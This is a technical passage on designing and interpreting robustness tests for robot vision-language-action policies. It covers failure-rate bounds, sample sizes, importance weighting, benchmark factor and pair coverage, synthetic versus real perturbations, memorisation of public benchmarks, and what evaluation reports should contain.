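Statistics can also limit the failure rate of whole rollouts, and this requires no knowledge of how the policy works. Suppose engineers draw 300 conditions independently from p(θ), run the policy once in each, and see no failures. If the true failure rate were P, the probability of this result would be (1 − P)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

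If none of n test runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A bound of 1% therefore takes about 300 runs, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the engineers sampled. Three hundred successes in winter give no bound on the failure rate in summer sun. Thirty runs at each of ten mug positions reveal less about new positions than one run at each of 300 positions. Even within the sampled distribution, tests can miss a severe weakness. If a certain glare always causes failure but occurs in only 0.5% of runs, there is a 22% chance that 300 runs will include none of it. If engineers repair the policy after a failure, they have to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

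### How many runs a comparison needs

Comparing two conditions takes more runs than many robot studies have. Suppose the failure rate is 10% in normal light and 20% in dim light. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

runs in each condition. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With 20 runs per condition, as in several of the physical trials, the failure rate would have to rise from 10% to about 47% for the same chance of detection.

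Matched pairs, like those in RoboCasa-Shift, can reduce the number of trials needed. If dim light caused new failures in 12% of the pairs and new successes in 2%, about 110 pairs would be enough.

### Turning search results into everyday failure rates

The share of rollouts that fail during an adversarial search, such as Eva-VLA's, is usually much higher than the failure rate in everyday use, because the search is designed to find conditions that cause failures.

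Importance weighting can correct for this. If the search draws conditions from a distribution q(θ), and the robot meets them in use with distribution p(θ), the everyday failure rate is

E_q[fail · p(θ)/q(θ)],

where "fail" is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a success. Each failure counts for less if the search tried its condition more often than the robot would meet it, and for more if the search tried it less often.

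Suppose glare occurs in 1% of everyday runs, but a search uses it in half of its 1,000 rollouts. The policy fails in 200 of the 500 rollouts with glare and 10 of the 500 without, a raw failure rate of 21%. The weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 with glare and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 without, so the corrected rate is

(200 × 0.02 + 10 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 2.4%.

Most of this estimate comes from the ten failures without glare, which makes it slightly less precise than an estimate from 1,000 ordinary runs. The search would help far more if the robot failed only under a rare kind of glare. If that glare occurred in one run in a thousand, 1,000 ordinary runs would have a 37% chance of missing it entirely, while the weighted search would estimate the failure rate closely.

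The correction requires knowing both p, the distribution of conditions in use, and q, the distribution the search draws from. The search must also have some chance of trying every condition in which the robot could fail in use. A search that narrows to one kind of glare provides no information about failures elsewhere. CMA-ES draws each batch from a distribution that the tester can record, but the scenes left in an archive such as Q-DEG's have no known q, because the search chose which to keep by their results. Often p is unknown, as it was for Tesla's cars in glare.

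A tester who knows p for several workplaces can reuse the same rollouts for each, if the policy fails equally often under a given condition in all of them. In a kitchen where glare occurred in 10% of runs, the 1,000 rollouts above would give a failure rate of 5.8%.

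## Designing benchmarks that find failures and explain them

Engineers can apply test results to a new workplace only if the tests varied the conditions that matter there. Benchmark designers decide this when they choose which factors to vary, how far to vary them and in what combinations. Testing any of these more thoroughly takes more rollouts, which usually leaves fewer for the others.

### Choosing factors and ranges

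ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a system can't perceive its surroundings correctly. It defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. In its example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the system's poor accuracy is a "performance insufficiency".

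The standard doesn't cover robot arms, but their testers can also name both the condition and the weakness. "Lighting" is too vague to test. A designer can use "low sun through the west window saturates the image around the mug" to decide to vary the height of the sun and count saturated pixels. ISO also calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established that it can contribute to the hazard. Every factor in a new benchmark is potential in this sense until test results show that it can contribute.

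The range of each factor can come from the operational design domain, the standard's term for the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a kitchen robot, an engineer could log the light on the worktop for a few weeks and test at the lowest and highest readings. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends testing both ends of every range and setting a minimum number of tests for each part of the range.

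A benchmark whose strongest disturbance is too mild can hide a large difference between models. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Under mild motion blur, π0.5 and TBD-VLA both kept about two-thirds of their undisturbed success rates. Under strong blur, TBD-VLA still kept about two-thirds, but π0.5 kept only 0.5%.

The timing of a change matters too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) compares changes made before an attempt with similar ones made during it. The model LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera changed beforehand and 60.8% when it changed partway through. When the object's destination moved instead, the model succeeded 56.7% of the time if the move came beforehand and 29.2% if it came partway through.

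Designers should fix the levels of each factor before they see any model's results, because otherwise they can make a factor look harmful or harmless by adjusting its range. In RoboCasa-Shift, Wang and colleagues set their levels by checking rendered images and starting states, without running a policy. The drawback is that some levels reveal little. Their three levels of dimming, for example, took 240 rollouts but hardly changed the success rate.

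Dropping factors that seem to duplicate others may save few rollouts. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in photographs, tested whether pairs of image disturbances affected the same models most, and only eight of 253 pairs had a correlation of 0.8 or more. Even a long list of factors includes only what its designers thought of, so some of the budget should go to an open-ended search, such as the one that found that teal vehicles confused a driving network.

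### Checking that the changed task is still possible

Simple limits rule out many impossible tests. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) limits how far it moves or tips objects so that they stay visible, within reach and inside the workspace. Other limits depend on two factors together. *RoboVAST* (2026), a testing tool for mobile robots, can require that the goal be reachable given where the obstacles are. It excludes impossible scenarios when calculating how much of the test space a benchmark covers.

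People can catch what the rules miss, but their review takes many hours. LIBERO-Pro2.0 applies 42 kinds of change to 40 tasks, and 1,648 of the 1,680 possible versions passed its checks. In each of six rounds, reviewers examined recordings of two π0.5 rollouts per version, for a total of 19,776 rollouts and more than 82 hours of video.

Those versions contain one change each, and combining two valid changes can produce an impossible task. With one of the benchmark's combinations, five models succeeded between 69.6% and 99.2% of the time with either change alone, but only 9.2% to 12.9% with both. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents this as evidence that robustness to separate changes doesn't carry over to combinations, but the combination may instead have made most of the tasks impossible. The five models are quite different, yet they scored almost the same, and a model that always solved one of the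 benchmark's eight test tasks and never solved the other seven would score 12.5%. Results for each task could help settle which explanation is right.

A program that knows the position of every object can show that a successful movement exists, but not that the cameras reveal enough to find it. A person who operates the arm using only the robot's camera images tests both, but this takes too long for thousands of versions. A practical compromise is to use the program on every version and a person on those that no model solves.

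A robot should sometimes stop instead of carrying out an instruction. *OGAM* (2026) uses a language model to label each instruction as feasible, infeasible or hazardous, and people then check the labels. A benchmark should score infeasible and hazardous instructions separately, because the usual scoring rule would count a correct refusal of a dangerous instruction as a failure.

### Covering pairs of levels

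Suppose a benchmark has seven factors with five levels each, including the nominal level. Testing every combination would take 5⁷ = 78,125 conditions. Covering every pair of levels takes far fewer. There are 21 pairs of factors with 25 pairs of levels each, or 525 in all, and a single test covers 21 of them. The minimum is therefore

525 / 21 = 25 tests.

For six factors, 25 tests are enough. Number the levels from 0 to 4, and for every i and j from 0 to 4 set the six factors to

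i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j, i + 4j,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Any two of these values determine i and j, so every pair of levels appears exactly once. A seventh factor doesn't fit this pattern and needs a few more tests. *OGAM* used the same idea to reduce 234 robot instructions, made by combining actions, objects and destinations, to 90.

If dim light and a moved camera always cause a failure together, a test set that covers all pairs of levels will include that failure. If they cause it only half the time, a single rollout has a 50% chance of missing it, and four rollouts have a 6% chance. Failures that need three particular levels are easier to miss. Three factors with five levels each have 125 combinations, and 25 tests can cover at most a fifth of them. Tests can also miss failures that occur only between two tested levels of a factor.

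Pair coverage is also poor at explaining the failures it finds. A failed test contains 21 pairs of levels, any of which could be responsible. In the smallest design, each pair appears in only one test, so no other test can rule it out. To find the cause, an engineer has to re-run the failed test, restoring one factor at a time and keeping the others fixed. If restoring either the light or the camera removes the failure, but restoring any other factor does not, the light and the camera were jointly responsible.

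Severe levels create a further problem, because a typical test in this design changes five or six of the seven factors at once. A policy that can't tolerate any change of camera position would fail about four-fifths of the tests, and those failures would hide the effects of the other factors.

To measure how each pair of factors interacts, an experimenter has to change both and leave the rest nominal. This takes 21 pairs × 16 combinations = 336 conditions, plus 28 with one change and the nominal condition, or 365 in total. At ten rollouts each, that is 3,650 rollouts, compared with 250 for a 25-test design. Testing single factors first and pairing only the harmful ones saves rollouts. If three of the seven are harmful, 48 paired conditions remain. This shortcut misses factors that are harmful only in combination, so a pair-coverage test is still worth running alongside it.

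### Whether synthetic changes can replace real ones

Most of these tests are practical only if a computer makes the changes. Such tests are useful for choosing between models if the model that does better in synthetic rain also does better in real rain. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested this for visual navigation, in which software works out a camera's path from its images while building a map.

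They compared three systems. ORB-SLAM2 matches distinctive points using rules that people designed. DPVO and DROID-SLAM use neural networks, with DPVO tracking small patches and DROID-SLAM matching the whole image. The researchers made 115 altered versions of one recorded drive, at five levels of severity:

- 65 with changes to the flat image, such as blur, noise or brightness
- 35 with more physical effects, such as fog that thickens with distance
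- 15 with two changes together, such as rain and altered contrast

The researchers measured how far each estimated path strayed from the true one. The ranking of the two learned systems depended on how the change had been made. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons with flat-image changes, while DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons with physical effects and in 14 of 15 with combined changes.

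The researchers then ran the systems on real drives in three kinds of difficult conditions. The table shows which learned system was more accurate and by how much. The synthetic results are averaged over the five severity levels.

| Synthetic change | Result | Real drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
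| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.85 m |

The rain and fog versions predicted the right order, but the lighting version did not. Thomas and colleagues suggest that changing brightness and contrast does not reproduce headlights, uneven light, automatic exposure or motion blur in the dark.

Three comparisons are too few to establish that synthetic rain and fog are reliable. If the synthetic and real rankings were unrelated, at least two of the three would still match half the time. Always predicting that DROID-SLAM would do better would have been right as often as the synthetic tests were. The real drives also followed different routes from the synthetic one, and the ranking of the two systems changed between routes even in undisturbed recordings, so the route may explain the evening result. A more elaborate change did not always give a better prediction.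 Brightness and contrast changes, applied separately, each favoured DPVO, as did the real evening drive.

The study also shows why a benchmark should count missing answers separately from inaccurate ones. ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in only 62 of 101 attempts with synthetic changes. The two learned systems always returned a path, but under the physical and combined changes it was often off by more than 100 metres. Reporting only the average error over completed runs would leave out ORB-SLAM2's failed attempts, and reporting only the completion rate would hide the learned systems' errors.

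A poor imitation of one condition can change how models rank. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, synthetic snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models. Designers can make synthetic weather more realistic by matching it to photographs. *CrowdCC* does this for rain and snow, requiring the statistics of synthetic images to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those for real weather. According to *CrowdCC*, however, this checks appearance, not whether models rank the same way in real weather. Checking the ranking requires running at least a few models in the real condition, which is expensive but doesn't have to be repeated for every new model.

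### Memorisation and public tests

A fixed public benchmark tests every model under the same conditions. In LIBERO-MOR, for example, each model attempts the same 13,200 altered tasks. Two models that both had 95% nominal success scored 57.4% and 49.7% on these tasks, and the difference can't come from one model getting easier tasks. But developers can train on a public test, or on something very close to it.

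In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that high scores on the original LIBERO mostly reflected memorisation, because its test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' positions. They told policies to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, then changed the scene or the instruction. When they put alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where it had been. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm carried on as before.

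Moving the object more than a short distance also reduced success to zero. In the official results, averaged over four task suites, π0.5 succeeded 96.0% of the time when objects looked different and 95.8% when the instruction was reworded, but 20.8% when objects changed places and 0.8% when the task changed.

The tests with moved objects provide the best evidence that the policies had learned locations. Carrying on after a nonsense instruction is weaker evidence, because the training data contained no examples in which the right response was to do nothing. *Leap-VLA* added 240 such examples, but the robot was still moving in about 41% of video frames when an instruction named an object that wasn't there. Also training the model to state whether the objects were present reduced this to zero, and the robot still completed all 20 tasks that were possible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which comes from an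 overlapping team, concludes that failures like those in LIBERO-PRO do not by themselves establish memorisation.

Results for OpenVLA-OFT show more directly that training for one benchmark may not help on another. Training on varied LIBERO-Plus scenes had raised the model's score on that benchmark, especially when the camera moved. But on the static changes in LIBERO-Pro2.0, the model scored 59.2% with this training and 59.3% without it. On the tasks that vary the goal, the version with this training never succeeded when the camera changed before the attempt. The two benchmarks change different things, so these results don't prove that the model had memorised LIBERO-Plus, but they do show that a higher LIBERO-Plus score does not always mean greater robustness elsewhere.

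Scores on a public test such as LIBERO-PRO aren't always comparable either, because papers differ in how they run the test and how their systems prepare for it. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports 20 attempts per task for each change, while *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) used ten of the 50 available starting states. The system in *Harness VLA* (2026) explored one version of each altered task and stored what it learned before its scored attempts on ten others. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), adding tools and error recovery to π0.5, without any such exploration or further training, raised its average from 12.8% to 53.3% on six sets of altered tasks.

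### Hidden conditions and a fixed search budget

A search tailored to each model finds more failures and is much harder for developers to prepare for. Eva-VLA's search, for example, found positions for a picture on the table that made π0.5 fail far more often than random positions did. But if each model is tested under conditions chosen to make it fail, a model's higher failure rate may mean only that the search worked better on it.

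A benchmark could combine the two approaches by including a public set of conditions for development and a hidden set redrawn each year from the same published ranges. It would also include a search that uses the same method, ranges and number of rollouts for every model.

Suppose each model gets 3,000 rollouts for the third part. The search uses 2,000 of them to select 25 conditions, and the other 1,000 are used to test the model 40 more times in each condition. Only these new attempts count, because the search favours conditions where the model failed partly by chance, so its results overstate the failure rate. To compare models fairly, the organisers could also run every model in the conditions found for the others. All the models would then face the same set of conditions, with 25 selected against each model.

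Even when the settings are hidden, developers can prepare for the published factors. For *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, researchers trained π0.5 on five kinds of change using only eight tasks, then tested it on eight others. Its average success under those changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the arm's path, but reached only 20.8% with a changed camera. Such preparation is welcome if it makes robots cope better with obstacles in general. To learn how a model handles a change nobody prepared for, the organisers would have to keep a whole factor secret.

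This design takes more work than a public download because the organisers have to run every model themselves, as Yakefu and colleagues' online service does with physical robots. Developers who submit many versions can gradually work out what the hidden set contains, so the organisers need to limit submissions and replace the settings. A search method may also find one model's weaknesses more easily than another's. Repeating the search from different starting points would show how much the results vary by chance, but it would not remove this bias.

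### What a report should contain

Small omissions can make a result impossible to interpret. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three of its authors watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one a success. The paper recommends writing a detailed success rule in advance and having someone else apply it. It also recommends alternating between policies during a session without telling the evaluator which one is running.

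Recording the starting scenes can expose unintended changes. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from the same positions. If its true success rate were still 65%, eight attempts would all fail only about once in 4,400 times.

A test meant to match the training conditions can differ from them unnoticed. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) reports that one widely used program for running LIBERO renders the object suite darker than its training demonstrations, with an average pixel value of 102 instead of 137. Cowling recommends comparing test images with training images to catch such differences. He also warns that camera settings can reset without notice when someone reconnects a camera, and that correcting a wrong setting after training also changes the conditions.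 He recommends locking the exposure at its training value when testing how well the policy itself tolerates changes in light.

| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Success rule | Written before testing, with the steps that count as partial progress |
| Physical settings | Light in lux at the table, its colour and direction, camera position in centimetres and degrees |
| Camera settings | Exposure, gain, white balance, focus and frame rate |
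| Image statistics | Brightness, contrast and saturation, compared with the training images |
| Starting scenes and seeds | Enough to repeat each rollout, with a check that an unchanged repeat gives the same result |
| Repeats and intervals | Number of rollouts per condition and a 95% interval for each rate |
| Results by factor and pair | Rates at each level, including combinations |
| Re-runs | For each cause named, how many failures disappeared when only that factor was restored |

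Most of this takes little effort to record. The repeats and the paired conditions take more, but an average can't replace them. On LIBERO-Plus, for example, *Leap-VLA* and OpenVLA-OFT have nearly equal overall success rates, 69.2% and 69.6%. But *Leap-VLA* succeeds far more often when the camera or starting position changes, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeds far more often when the light or background changes.

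The table below uses invented numbers to show how a report might present such results. Each rate comes from the same 200 starting scenes and seeds, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Condition | Model A success | Model B success |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95% (91–97) | 95% (91–97) |
| Dim light | 92% (87–95) | 60% (53–67) |
| Camera moved | 58% (51–65) | 90% (85–93) |
| Image noise | 84% (78–88) | 84% (78–88) |
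| Average of the three changes | 78% | 78% |
| Dim light and camera moved | 55% (48–62) | 25% (20–31) |
| Failures with both changes that disappeared when the light was restored | 6 of 90 | 130 of 150 |
| Failures with both changes that disappeared when the camera was restored | 74 of 90 | 70 of 150 |

The two models have the same average, but B is better for a workshop with steady lamps and a camera that people often bump, while A is better for one with a fixed camera and changing daylight. When the lighting and camera position both change, A is much better. Multiplying the separate effects predicts about 56% success for A and 57% for B. A's actual success rate is close to its prediction, but B's is far lower, so the two changes together harm B more than their separate effects predict.

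The last two rows show what causes the joint failures. For A, it is almost always the camera. For B, restoring the light prevents most of them, and at least 50 would disappear if either the light or the camera alone were restored. These re-runs need no extra rollouts here because restoring the light in a scene with both changes gives the scene with only the camera moved, which the experimenter has already run with the same seed.
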